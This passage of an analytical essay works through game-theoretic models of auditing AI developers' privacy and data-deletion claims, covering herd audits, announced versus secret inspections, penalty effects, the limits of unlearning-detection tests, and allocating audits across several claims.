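A developer that anticipates the auditor's response therefore complies when the information cost is 0.1 and takes the high budget when it is 10. At the higher cost, the auditor barely reacts to the output, and even the high-budget developer passes 49.5% of the time. Between these two costs, the breach grows in steps, with the developer moving from compliance to the middle budget at about 0.112 and to the high budget at about 0.164.

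At a cost of 0.1, compliance is only narrowly the developer's best choice. If β fell from 1 to 0.85, the middle budget would yield 0.430, the high budget 0.426 and compliance 0.425. The developer complies only if β is at least about 0.9.

### Does the developer really lead?

The calculation so far treats the developer as a Stackelberg leader, which compares budgets knowing that the auditor will respond differently to each one. Yang and colleagues (2024) also describe their game as a Stackelberg game, but they solved it differently. They derived the auditor's best rule for a given developer strategy, then found the developer's best budget with that rule held fixed. A developer reasoning this way ignores the effect of its own choice on the auditor's rule, as a player in a simultaneous game would.

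The next table gives the developer's payoffs at an information cost of 0.1. Each row fixes the budget that the auditor expects an irresponsible developer to use, which determines the auditor's rule.

| Auditor expects | Claimed budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Middle | 0.542 | 0.488 | 0.535 |
| High | 0.527 | 0.438 | 0.449 |

A developer that moves first chooses among the diagonal entries, where the auditor's expectation matches the budget. The best of these is 0.500 for compliance. If the auditor's rule is fixed, the developer instead chooses among the entries in a single row. A budget is stable if it gives the best entry in the row where the auditor expects that budget.

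Compliance isn't stable. If the auditor expects it, she ignores the output, and the developer can choose the high budget and get 0.800. Certain compliance failed in the simultaneous inspection game for the same reason. The middle budget isn't stable either, since the high budget gives the developer 0.535 in that row. In the last row, compliance would give the developer 0.527, more than the high budget (0.449) or the middle one (0.438).

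Even so, the high budget is the stable choice under the 2024 derivation, because Yang and colleagues assume that an irresponsible developer never uses the claimed budget (Assumption 3), which removes the first column of payoffs. With the same numbers, the developer therefore complies if it leads and can choose any budget, but commits the largest breach if it takes the auditor's rule as given and is not allowed to comply.

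If the first column is restored and the rule stays fixed, no single budget is stable, so the irresponsible developer has to randomise. It is indifferent between the claimed and high budgets when it chooses the high one about 48% of the time. Because half of developers are irresponsible, about 24% of all developers end up in breach.

Randomising can also help a leader. Yang and colleagues show that the irresponsible developer does not need to randomise, but their proof depends on the auditor's rule being fixed. A leader that could commit to using the high budget a third of the time and complying otherwise would earn about 0.551, compared with 0.500 from always complying. It is doubtful that users could ever learn of such a policy, as with the known rate of hidden breaches in the inspection game.

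The 0.500 payoff for compliance is also odd, because the model counts it as an error when an auditor passes a developer of the irresponsible type, even if that developer has complied. Her suspicion therefore stays at one half. If she knew that both types were complying, she would pass everyone, and the payoff for compliance would be 1. That is more than the high budget's payoff even at an information cost of 10, which is 0.795. The result that a high information cost leads to a breach therefore depends on users who stay suspicious whatever the developer does. Real users may be like that, but such users have not observed the leader's move.

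### Does easy access to information deter breaches?

Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in their abstract that herd audits are viable when auditors can easily acquire information, and they add in the introduction that a developer is then less likely to depart significantly from its claim. But in Remark 4 they write that when λ is small, "an irresponsible developer is more likely to violate the claim", and the two statements about the developer cannot both be true in general.

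The neighbouring remarks fit the abstract. Under Remark 3, the developer violates as much as possible when λ is infinite. Remark 5 covers a large λ. Its wording is loose, but it seems to mean that even a developer that cares a great deal about passing will then commit a serious breach. This is correct in the example, where a developer that moves first and faces an information cost of 10 would need a β of more than 50 to prefer the middle budget to the high one.

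The example mostly supports the abstract as well. Under leadership, a rise in the information cost from 0.1 to 10 moved the developer from compliance to the high budget. If the auditor's rule stays fixed and the developer may comply, the share of irresponsible developers in breach falls as information gets cheaper:

| Information cost | Share of irresponsible developers in breach |
|---|---|
| above about 0.21 | 100% |
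| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 24% |

In the 2024 derivation itself, with a fixed rule and no option to comply, the developer chooses the high budget at every information cost when β = 1, because moving from the middle to the high budget gains 0.2 of accuracy and can lower the chance of passing by at most 0.2. When β = 2, the developer chooses the middle budget at an information cost of 0.1 and the high budget at a cost of 10, so a lower information cost again makes the breach smaller.

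Remark 4 can hold in one special case, where the accuracy gained from the high budget is slightly larger (0.32 instead of 0.3) and the leading developer is not allowed to comply. At an information cost of 0.1, the developer prefers the middle budget (a payoff of 0.488 against 0.469). At a cost of 0.02, it prefers the high budget (0.420 against 0.400). At the lower cost, the auditor is sharper and fails almost everyone who produces a 1, so a moderate breach no longer earns much leniency and the developer may as well take the full gain. Economists who study law enforcement call this a problem of marginal deterrence. If the punishment for a small offence is nearly as bad as that for a large one, offenders have little reason to stop at the small one. The case depends on the ban on compliance, because a developer free to comply would do so at both costs, for a payoff of 0.500.

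The most likely explanation is that Remark 4 contains a slip and should read "less likely". In the abstract of the 2025 article, Yang and colleagues describe herd audits as a deterrent to negligent behaviour, which supports this reading.

Assumption 3 is a more serious problem than the remark. Yang and colleagues wanted to learn whether users' audits give developers an incentive to keep their claims, but under this assumption one type of developer always complies and the other never does. The share that complies is therefore the prior, which is an input to the model, and an audit can change only how far the irresponsible type exceeds the promised budget. Finding out whether an audit makes a developer comply requires dropping the assumption, as in the calculations above, and the answer then depends on who leads.

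The extended model keeps the two developer types, responsible and irresponsible, but Yang's project page, *Herd Accountability from Auditing Privacy-Preserving Algorithms*, uses the word "negligent" for the second. Neither the page nor the 2025 abstract makes clear whether a negligent developer may choose to comply.

The new word describes some real breaches better than the mathematics does. *Debugging Differential Privacy*, which the 2025 article cites, describes errors in privacy software and proofs as surprisingly common and often very hard to detect. The program audited in that paper had such an error. Its developers had not weighed accuracy against the risk of exposure, and a developer that doesn't know its true privacy budget cannot choose it strategically. An audit threat could still influence such a developer by making it worthwhile to test the code before release. A model of that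 decision would need to treat effort as what the developer chooses and the budget as the uncertain result.

Making information easier to acquire also does not help if the output reveals nothing. Yang and colleagues assume that outputs become easier to tell apart as the true budget moves further from the claimed one. But the membership test of Noor and colleagues could not distinguish budgets of 3, 5 and 8, so an auditor who relied on it would pass all three equally often, however easy the information was to acquire. The model implies that the developer would then choose the largest. The model works better for a developer that drops the protection altogether, which the attacks of Noor and colleagues easily exposed.

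Even when the outputs are informative, the auditor can't apply the formula without knowing the probability of each output under the claimed budget and under the breach she suspects. Few phone or chatbot users could work out these probabilities. Tang and colleagues had to reverse-engineer Apple's software just to learn its budget. The model represents all such difficulties with the single number λ, although some are better described as missing evidence than as evidence that is harder to get.

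The second auditing problem, where the developer is strategic, has a further flaw. In the first problem, Yang and colleagues weight each kind of error by the probability that it can arise, but in the second they omit these weights. The omission makes no difference with equal priors, but suppose that 95% of developers are responsible and the auditor sees an output of 1. If irresponsible developers use the high budget, Bayes' rule still gives a 91% chance of compliance, so an auditor who minimises errors would pass everyone. The model's auditor instead fails 48% of the developers that produce this output at λ = 0.1, and 94% at λ = 0.05, so making information easier to acquire leads to more false accusations. Restoring the weights would fix this, and anyone who applies the model to a market of mostly honest developers should do so.

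### What do rewards add?

The extended framework adds a third-party organisation that hands out rewards and penalties. The developer still picks a budget first, and then an auditor with a given λ decides how to gather information and reaches a verdict. Yang and colleagues conclude in *Herd Accountability of Privacy-Preserving Algorithms* that both well-designed rewards and easy access to information make auditors surer of their verdicts.

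The 2024 formula shows why rewards should have this effect. The auditor's behaviour depends on the gap between her payoffs from a right and a wrong verdict, divided by λ. In the example the gap is 1. A reward of R for every correct verdict widens it to 1 + R, which affects her behaviour exactly as dividing λ by 1 + R would. An organisation that can't make information easier to obtain can therefore pay auditors to work harder instead.

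The rewards may have to be large, however. A leading developer in the example complies only if the effective information cost is below about 0.112. This requires a reward of about 8 per correct verdict for an auditor with λ = 1, or eight times her loss from an error, and about 88 for an auditor with λ = 10. Publishing the test tools and the privacy budget could well be cheaper than paying novices that much.

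The effect of the reward also depends on which verdicts earn it. If the organisation pays 1 for each correct report of a breach and nothing for a correct report of compliance, an auditor with a loss of 1 for either error should report a breach whenever its probability exceeds one third, instead of one half. She will catch more breaches but also fail more compliant developers, which offsets part of the gain in deterrence.

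To pay for correct verdicts, the organisation must find out which ones were correct. If it could do this cheaply every time, it would not need the users. The scheme makes more sense if the organisation can establish the truth only occasionally, say by commissioning a full technical audit of a few products each year, and pays the users whose verdicts the audit confirms. Users would then discount the reward by the chance of such an audit, so the reward would have to be even larger. If one product in ten gets a full audit, the reward must rise from 8 to 80.

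### One auditor at a time

Although the model is called a herd audit, its developer faces a single user, drawn from a population in which λ varies, and Yang and colleagues solve the game for that user's λ. They compare auditors with high and low information costs, but they don't work out what a developer should do when it faces a mixture of them, or how individual verdicts combine into a public judgement. The project page for the extended framework likewise describes one auditor with one epistemic factor.

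Suppose the example has two kinds of users, experts with an information cost of 0.1 and casual users with a cost of 10, and one user chosen at random delivers the verdict. The developer moves first and knows the proportions. It takes the high budget unless at least 83% of users are experts, and it complies only if about 90% are. A few experts among many casual users would therefore do little to deter it, provided that only one verdict counts and every user is equally likely to give it.

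At an information cost of 0.1, an auditor who expects the high budget catches a high-budget developer 85% of the time, but she also fails a compliant one 47% of the time because she has seen only one output. The result changes if eleven such auditors each see a separate output and the public concludes that there was a breach only when at least eight of them report one.

| | Breach at the high budget caught (d) | Compliant developer failed (f) | β needed to deter a breach |
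|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 85% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Eight of eleven | 93% | 8% | 0.35 |

The group of eleven catches more breaches than a single auditor and makes far fewer false accusations. The value the developer has to place on passing falls by more than half. These figures assume that each auditor's rule stays fixed and that the auditors err independently. Users who read the same forum post or run the same flawed test would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be closer to one auditor than to eleven. Some may also leave the work to others, since everyone benefits when somebody else reports a breach.

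The voting rule also matters. If a simple majority of six were enough to condemn a developer, the group would still fail a compliant developer about 43% of the time, only slightly less often than a single auditor does. It would also catch nearly every breach at the high budget, so the β needed to deter a breach would fall, but only to about 0.53. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed studying users' audits alongside a central audit centre, which could set the number of reports needed before it acts.

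## Should an auditor announce how hard it will inspect?

A central auditor, unlike individual users, can decide how many tests to run and then either publish the number or keep it secret. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the two policies for developers' duty under privacy law to delete a person's data on request.

Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would remove it, but this costs too much for large models. Machine unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that adjust a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw the data. Unlearning usually makes the model less accurate, and users can't tell whether the developer has done it. Lin and colleagues point to the photo app Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which both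 kept personal data after people asked them to delete it. Even an honest developer would struggle to prove compliance. According to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), how to show that the data is gone is still an open question.

### What each side chooses

The ε of differential privacy measures deletion, again with a tiny allowance δ for failure. It compares the developer's model after unlearning with a model trained without the deleted data. At ε = 0, nobody could tell the two models apart, and an infinite ε means that the developer ignored the request. The developer, whom the paper calls the operator, chooses ε. In the simulations, any ε above 0.1 breaches the minimum standard.

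Stricter deletion reduces the model's performance. The reduction is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G summarises the model's size and other characteristics. Lin and colleagues took this form from a theoretical upper bound on a model's test loss, and set G at 2,000 after experiments with a small classifier of handwritten digits. If 2% of the data must be deleted, the reduction is 0.8/ε, or 8 at the standard.

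That figure is much too high to take literally. On cross-entropy, the measure of loss used in training, a model that gave all ten digits equal probability would score about 2.3. The developer could replace its product with random guessing and lose less than the formula implies it would by meeting the standard. Lin and colleagues say they wanted the right shape of curve, not precise values, and the numbers below are likewise meant to illustrate the mechanism.

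The auditor chooses the inspection intensity m, the number of tests, at a cost of 1 each. (A fractional m is an average.) In the model, one test misses the remaining influence of the data with probability e^(−ε). The tests are independent and the developer fails if it fails any of them, so the detection probability is 1 − e^(−mε). A developer that fails pays a fine of 20 and must bring the model to the standard, which costs 8 in performance. It therefore ends up with −28 if it fails and −0.8/ε if it passes:

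developer's payoff = −(0.8/ε) × e^(−mε) − 28 × (1 − e^(−mε)).

The auditor counts fines as income and gives equal weight to money and to compliance:

auditor's payoff = ½ × [20 × (1 − e^(−mε)) − m] − ½ × ε.

### If the number of tests is secret

When the auditor keeps m secret, the game is simultaneous and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

For the developer, a slightly larger ε reduces the performance cost at a rate of 0.8/ε². It also reduces the chance of passing at a proportional rate of m, and failing is worse than passing by 28 − 0.8/ε. The best ε balances the two effects:

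0.8/ε² = m × (28 − 0.8/ε), or m × (28ε² − 0.8ε) = 0.8.

A developer that expects one test chooses an ε of 0.184. If it expects four tests, it chooses exactly 0.1, and if it expects ten, it chooses 0.070. Each extra test lowers ε by less than the one before, and no number of tests can push it below about 0.029, because at that point the performance loss is 28, which is as bad for the developer as failing the audit.

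The auditor can't influence ε with a number that the developer never sees, so it looks only at fines minus costs. One more test brings in expected fines at a rate of 20ε × e^(−mε). The auditor adds tests until this equals the cost of 1, which gives

m = ln(20ε)/ε

if ε is above 0.05, and no tests otherwise. Putting the two responses together gives a single equation:

(28ε − 0.8) × ln(20ε) = 0.8.

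The left side is zero at ε = 0.05 and rises steadily from there, so there is exactly one solution. The developer chooses an ε of about 0.084, the auditor runs about 6.2 tests, and the developer fails the audit 40% of the time.

### If the auditor announces it

An auditor that announces m before the developer acts is a Stackelberg leader, so it compares the payoffs it would get after the developer responds to each possible value of m.

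| Announced tests | Developer's ε | Chance of a fine | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 17% | 1.09 |
| 2.7 | 0.119 | 27% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 33% | 1.25 |
| 6.2 | 0.084 | 40% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 50% | −0.02 |

The auditor does best by announcing about 2.7 tests. An auditor that can commit never does worse by announcing, because it can announce the 6.2 tests it would have run in secret, and the developer would respond with the same ε. Blocki and colleagues also note that a committed auditor does better than in any Nash equilibrium of their game.

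Commitment eliminated breaches in the two-by-two game, but here it produces one by raising the developer's ε from 0.084, which meets the standard, to 0.119, which does not. Announcing four tests would have kept the developer at the standard and lowered the auditor's payoff by only 0.07.

The auditor accepts the breach because weaker deletion brings in more fines. From the secret equilibrium, raising ε by 0.01 increases expected fines by about 0.74 and counts as a loss of only 0.01 in compliance. The auditor therefore promises fewer tests to make the developer somewhat laxer. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing leads to fewer tests and weaker deletion whenever the auditor cares enough about money relative to compliance. At these numbers, compliance would need about 74 times the weight of money to reverse the result. With 200 times the weight, the auditor would announce about 9.6 tests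 and the developer would choose an ε of 0.071. Announcing therefore helps the auditor pursue its own goal, which may differ from what the law requires.

Lin and colleagues attribute the auditor's higher surplus to lower test costs and more fine revenue. In this example, fine revenue falls from 8.1 to 5.4, but the surplus still rises because the auditor saves 3.5 on tests.

Whether the announced solution breaches the standard also depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of 25, its ε is about 0.097, just within the standard. The simulations also allow for a small rate of false alarms, which changes ε to about 0.082 in the secret solution and 0.109 in the announced one.

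### Would the developer believe the announcement?

This auditor is tempted to run more tests than it announced, whereas the earlier one was tempted to skip announced audits to save money. Once the developer has settled on 0.119, the auditor's best response is 7.3 tests, which would raise its surplus from 2.8 to about 4.3. The auditor therefore has to convince the developer that it won't add tests. If the developer suspects extra tests, it will delete more carefully, and both sides will return to the secret equilibrium. A published budget or a contract for a fixed number of tests might make the promise credible, provided that nobody can quietly add more.

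A weakness of the secret equilibrium is that the developer must guess m correctly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies how audits deter people from gaming automated classifiers. It makes the general point that a committed audit rate itself deters people if they can see it, but if the rate is hidden, they respond to what they believe it to be. A developer that expects three tests when the auditor plans six will choose an ε of 0.113 and breach the standard by mistake. One that expects ten will delete more than it needs to. Secrecy therefore helps compliance only if developers tend to overestimate the number of tests.

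Regulators can also lead by announcing something other than effort. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), the regulators publish penalties, or equivalently the violations of fairness and privacy they will tolerate, and a model builder responds. European data protection authorities announce the subject of their joint checks. The European Data Protection Board, on which these authorities sit, reports in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that they chose the right to erasure in October 2024 and announced the start of the work in March 2025. Knowing the subject helps a company prepare, but its decision in the model depends on how many tests it will face.

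### What does a higher fine buy?

Lin and colleagues find that raising the fine improves deletion by less and less, which they call the penalty saturation effect. Solving the secret game again for other fines gives the following results:

| Fine | Developer's ε | Tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.269 | 1.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.151 | 2.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.045 | 13.1 | 44% |

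The first doubling of the fine lowers ε by 0.118 and the last by only 0.039. Each doubling still cuts ε by about 45%, however, so whether another is worthwhile depends on how much society values lowering ε by a few hundredths. The curve does flatten when there is more data to delete. At a deletion share of 25%, doubling the fine from 20 to 40 lowers ε only from 0.176 to 0.151. A forced correction at that share means a performance loss valued at 1,250 in the model, so the fine is a small part of what the developer stands to lose.

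Lin and colleagues conclude that very high penalties can impose social costs without a matching gain in compliance, and they see the legal caps on privacy fines as consistent with this. Their argument relies on a social cost that the game does not include, because in the game a larger fine always improves deletion.

Here a larger fine reduces ε and leads to more tests, whereas in Tsebelis's results a larger penalty left the breach rate unchanged and reduced the number of audits. The results differ partly because breaches here come in degrees, as they do in Leshem and Tabbach's model, and partly because the auditor counts the fine as income, so a larger fine makes testing more profitable. If the fine doubled from 20 to 40 and the auditor still ran 6.2 tests, ε would fall to 0.061. The additional tests reduce it further, to 0.045.

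### More deletion requests, fewer tests?

Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor may test less as deletion requests increase, although one would expect it to test more. They call this the unlearning audit paradox. As the share of data to be deleted grows, the developer loses more performance by deleting it, so it chooses a larger ε. A larger ε is easier to detect, which at first makes tests more worthwhile, so the auditor runs more of them. Once ε passes 2.718/20, or about 0.136, a few tests already catch most developers and further tests add little, so the auditor runs fewer.

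With a fine of 20, the secret equilibrium changes as follows:

| Share of data to delete | Developer's ε | Tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.060 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.166 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.176 | 7.1 | 72% |

After its peak, the number of tests falls by only about 3%, even as the deletion share grows more than fivefold. With a fine of 30, it falls by about 11%, from 11.0 tests to 9.8. With a fine below about 14, it doesn't fall at all over this range. The rise before the peak is much larger, with the number of tests more than doubling. A regulator planning its budget can therefore expect the need for tests to level off.

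### The size of the gains

Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that announced auditing raises the auditor's payoff by up to 2549.30% and the developer's by up to 74.60%, compared with what they call traditional risk-based auditing. In this benchmark, the auditor sets the number of tests from an estimate of the risk and the cost of testing, and ignores how the developer will respond. They adapted it from two technical papers on verifying unlearning, including *Has Approximate Machine Unlearning been evaluated properly?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). An auditor that anticipates the developer's response but keeps its tests secret raises its own payoff by up to 1404.84% over the benchmark, and the developer's by up to 72.09%. Compared with keeping the tests secret, announcing them raises the auditor's payoff by up to 562.69% and the developer's by up to 41.25%.

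All these figures are maxima. The percentage gains are largest when the deletion share is small, because the auditor's payoff is then close to zero. At a share of 2%, announcing raises the auditor's payoff from 0.91 to 1.32, or by 45%. At 1%, it raises the payoff from 0.11 to 0.40, or by more than 250%, although the absolute gain is smaller. At still smaller shares, the payoff under secrecy passes through zero, and near that point the percentage gain can be arbitrarily large.

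Lin and colleagues call announced auditing a win-win solution because both players gain. In the example, the developer's payoff also rises, from −17.0 to −12.5. But the people who asked for their data to be deleted are not players, and ε rises by about 40% for them.

### Could the tests detect this much?

The detection formula is the weakest part of the model. A small ε means that a properly retrained model and an unlearned one look almost the same, so a test that rarely accuses a compliant developer should also rarely catch anyone else. The paper's own first lemma implies as much. If F is the rate of false alarms and M the rate of misses, any test must satisfy two conditions:

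F + e^ε × M ≥ 1 − δ, and e^ε × F + M ≥ 1 − δ.

Lin and colleagues derive their formula from the first condition and assume that the auditor's test is as good as that condition allows. At small values of ε, the second condition is stricter. It limits the chance of a catch, 1 − M, to e^ε × F + δ, which is barely more than the false-alarm rate. If F is 1%, as in the simulations, and ε is 0.084, the formula gives a 9% chance that one test catches the developer, but the second condition allows at most 1.1%. Over 6.2 tests, the formula gives 44% and the second condition allows at most 6.5%, while a developer that had deleted everything would still fail 6.0% of the time. In the main analysis, which sets false alarms and δ to zero, the second condition rules out detection at any finite ε.

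The second condition is stricter whenever ε is below about 4.6 (for a false-alarm rate of 1%) or 2.9 (for 5%), and every equilibrium in the tables above has an ε far below both. If the auditor ran the same 6.2 tests and they performed only as well as the second condition allows, the developer's best choice would be an ε of about 0.53 instead of 0.084. Specific results, such as the 2.7 tests and the peak at a deletion share of 4.6%, depend on the formula, but the reasoning about commitment does not, since a leader can always announce what it would have done anyway.

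Real audits of unlearning also struggle at this scale. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) adapts the guessing game of privacy auditing to unlearning. The auditor randomly chooses which batches of data are trained on and then unlearned, guesses from the final model which batches those were, and again obtains a lower bound on ε. For one method with a mathematical guarantee, the bound stayed near zero even when the guaranteed ε was as loose as 100,000. Either the method deletes far better than its guarantee requires or the test misses most of what remains. On simpler problems, where theory and measurement should agree more closely, a guaranteed ε of 0.1 produced a bound of about 0.02 at most, so an auditor could not use such a test to separate 0.084 from 0.119.

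Gross failures seem easier to detect. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested methods without a guarantee on a standard set of small images, several bounds were around 80 and one method reached 142.5. That method's guarantee assumes a convex training problem, in which any minimum is the best one, and neural networks don't satisfy that assumption. A developer using it could be in serious breach while believing it was complying. Audits therefore seem able to deter developers from ignoring deletion or doing it badly, but not from exceeding a strict standard by a fifth, the kind of breach the announced equilibrium predicts.

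The tests require a lot of computation, too. For the methods with guarantees, the auditor divided the data into six batches, which can be split in half in 20 ways, and ran the whole procedure 50 times for each split to calibrate the test. That made 1,000 calibration runs before the 100 that counted. The auditor also needed the developer's training and unlearning procedures, the starting weights and the order of the data. Few developers would hand these over unless the law required it.

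Another problem is that the tests may not be independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several tests of the same model may make the same errors. *SMI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, with a proof that audits based on membership tests have an unavoidable error when applied to unlearned models. Repeating such a test won't average the error away. In the extreme case where all the tests fail or succeed together, 6.2 tests are no more likely to detect a violation than one, and the detection probability in the example falls from 40% to 8% under Lin and colleagues' formula.

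### Who pays the fine, and who keeps it?

In the secret equilibrium, the developer deletes the data more thoroughly than the rule requires, with an ε of 0.084 against a standard of 0.1. It still pays a fine 40% of the time, because a developer in the model pays whenever a test finds any trace of the data, and only perfect deletion is safe. The forced correction then moves ε from 0.084 to 0.1, which weakens the deletion and gives the developer back about 1.5 in performance.

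Suppose instead that the auditor may fine only developers whose ε exceeds 0.1. Announcing just over 0.91 tests would then be enough to make the developer meet the standard exactly, because a compliant developer can no longer be fined. But the auditor would collect no fines, and its payoff would be −0.51. If it announced slightly fewer tests, the developer would raise ε to about 0.19, and the auditor would collect fines again and have a payoff of 1.05. An auditor that values fines this much would therefore set its inspections just below the level that produces compliance.

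Lin and colleagues describe fines as tax revenue and suggest that they could support future regulatory budgets. European data protection authorities have rarely been funded directly by fines. ITPro's *GDPR fines* reports that Spain's regulator was, until recently, the only one to fund itself this way, while the law firm CMS reports that Spanish fines go to the state treasury.

If fines go elsewhere and the auditor doesn't count them, it has no reason to test in the secret game, because its payoff gives it no credit for forcing a correction. It therefore runs no tests, and the developer ignores deletion requests entirely. An auditor that can announce still has a reason to test, because the announcement changes what the developer does. With equal weights, it would announce about 0.19 tests, or roughly one for every five developers, and ε would be about 0.40. That is four times the standard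 but far better than no deletion. Announcing thus improves compliance most in this case, which Lin and colleagues leave out.

### The comparison of Europe and China

Lin and colleagues offer Europe and China as a real-world example of the audit paradox. They describe Europe as having mild fines, relatively few deletion requests and increasing audits, and China as having steep fines, many expected requests and decreasing audits. They claim only that these cases are qualitatively consistent with the paradox, but the evidence is weaker than even that claim suggests.

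Chinese companies arrange these audits themselves, using their own staff or an outside firm, rather than being inspected by a regulator. Huld (2025) describes this system, which took effect in May 2025, in *Personal Information Protection Audits in China*. The authorities can order an outside audit in certain cases, such as after a large data leak. The measures, translated into English in AppInChina's *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*, require at least one audit every two years for companies that handle the data of more than ten million people. This is less frequent only compared with a 2023 draft, which would have required annual audits above one million people. The measures cover all of personal information law, and Huld does not link the change to deletion requests.

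The maximum fines also differ less than the comparison implies. China's ceiling for serious violations is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Europe's is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines European authorities actually impose can be tiny. The examples in the EDPB report include a fine of €6,000 on a company that ignored deletion requests and one of €75,000, which a court reduced to €70,000. Lin and colleagues base their claim that European enforcement is mild on outcomes like these, but for China they cite only the severity of the law.

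The game model needs the share of training data that people want deleted, which neither side of the comparison measures. The EDPB report covers 764 organisations, more than half of them public bodies. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, though several authorities reported that complaints about data rights were rising. The recurring problems the authorities found included staff training, backups and anonymisation, but not unlearning in trained models.

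The sizes of the reductions don't match either. Moving from annual audits to one every two years halves the number required of China's largest data handlers, whereas the model predicts a fall of between 3% and 11% at the parameters used in the simulations.

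## How should limited inspections be spread across developers, claims and time?

So far the auditor has faced one developer with one claim. Most auditors can't check everything, so they also have to decide what to check. Blocki and colleagues built their audit games around this choice. In their example, a hospital can't examine every access to a patient record, and in the basic version of the game it can examine only one.

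### One auditor, several claims

In the terms used here, the auditor commits to a probability p of checking each claim and to a punishment x for a breach that it catches. The developer sees both and breaches whichever claim pays best. Its payoff from breaching claim i is

p_i × (gain if audited − x) + (1 − p_i) × (gain if not audited).

If the developer breaches claim j, the auditor's payoff is

p_j × (payoff if audited) + (1 − p_j) × (payoff if not audited) − k × x.

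The last term is the cost of punishing. Blocki and colleagues argue that heavy penalties make a hospital a fearful and less productive place to work, and the hospital bears this cost even if it never punishes anyone. Becker recommended making fines as large as possible because they cost little to impose, so his advice no longer follows if punishing is expensive.

To find the best policy, the auditor first assumes the developer will breach a particular claim. It then finds the inspection probabilities and punishment that maximize its own payoff, provided that no other breach would give the developer a higher payoff. It repeats this for every claim and keeps the best result.

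Suppose a developer has made three claims, would gain 4, 3 and 1 respectively from breaching them, and keeps the gain even if caught. The auditor can check one claim per period. As in the two-by-two game, the auditor loses 8 from a missed breach and 3 from a caught one, but here the audit is already paid for. If the punishment for a caught breach is x, the auditor must check the claims with probabilities of at least 4/x, 3/x and 1/x to deter every breach. These add up to 8/x, which can't exceed 1, so the punishment must be at least 8. At exactly 8, the auditor checks the three claims with probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

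If the punishment is only 4, the auditor can't deter every breach. It does best by checking the first claim with probability 0.625, the second with probability 0.375 and the third never. The developer then gains 1.5 from breaching either of the first two claims and would gain only 1 from breaching the third, so checking the third would be a waste. Blocki and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy either ignores a claim or checks it just often enough to make breaching it exactly as tempting as breaching the claim the developer chooses.

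With a punishment cost of k = 0.2 per unit, the auditor's payoffs are as follows:

| Punishment | What the developer does | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | breaches the first claim, which the auditor always checks | −3.0 |
| 4 | breaches the first claim, which the auditor checks 62.5% of the time | −5.7 |
| 8 | complies | −1.6 |

The moderate punishment is the worst of the three. It is high enough to push the developer away from a claim that the auditor always watches, but too low to make the developer comply. If k were above 0.375, the auditor would do best with no punishment.

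The best policy is also hard to compute because payoffs can fall and then rise again as the punishment increases, so an algorithm that keeps moving towards better punishments can get stuck at the wrong end of the range. For a fixed punishment, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. When the punishment can vary too, the constraints multiply it by the audit probabilities, and no efficient method is known for such problems in general. Blocki and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the shape of the best policy. For each guess about which claim the developer will breach, their algorithm comes within any chosen error e of the best payoff in time proportional to n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/e), where n is the number of claims and K is the number of binary digits in each input. There are n guesses to try, so doubling the number of claims multiplies the total running time by at most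 about 64, which is manageable. Not knowing what the developer would gain from each breach is more likely to hold an auditor back than the running time.

### Specialist inspectors and separate developers

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only some of the targets, as a manager might audit only her own staff. For any group of claims that only certain inspectors can check, the audit probabilities can't add up to more than the number of those inspectors.

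In the example, adding a second inspector who could check any claim would halve the punishment needed for full deterrence, from 8 to 4. If the first two claims concern privacy and only one of the inspectors can test privacy, the inspection probabilities for those claims must satisfy 4/x + 3/x ≤ 1, where x is the punishment. The punishment can then fall only to 7, so an audit body short of privacy experts gains little by hiring someone who can't test privacy.

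The number of such limits can grow exponentially with the number of inspectors, but Blocki and colleagues show that it stays manageable in common arrangements, including audits by line managers and by separate specialist teams. Rewriting the problem in terms of these limits made their computations up to three times faster for audit games and over a hundred times faster for related security games without a punishment level.

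The model has a single adversary who commits one violation, which could describe one developer choosing which promise to break but not three developers deciding separately. Suppose there is one inspector, the punishment is 5 and the three gains are 4, 3 and 1. If one developer chooses among the breaches, the auditor's best inspection probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which make each breach worth 1. With three developers who each have one of these breaches available, the same probabilities would lead all of them to breach. The auditor should instead check the first with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.2, which deters both but leaves the second undeterred. When there are too few inspections to deter every developer, fully deterring some is better than making every breach slightly less attractive.

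### Auditing the larger claims

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how to audit thousands of people who apply for benefits or credit when the auditor knows only what each of them has claimed. One of its examples is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays only applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets.

Each applicant has a true type, reports a type and receives the payment for the reported one. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each possible report. An audit always reveals a false report, and the liar then pays a penalty at least as large as the payment. Falsely reporting type k is therefore worth

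pay(k) − p_k × pen(k),

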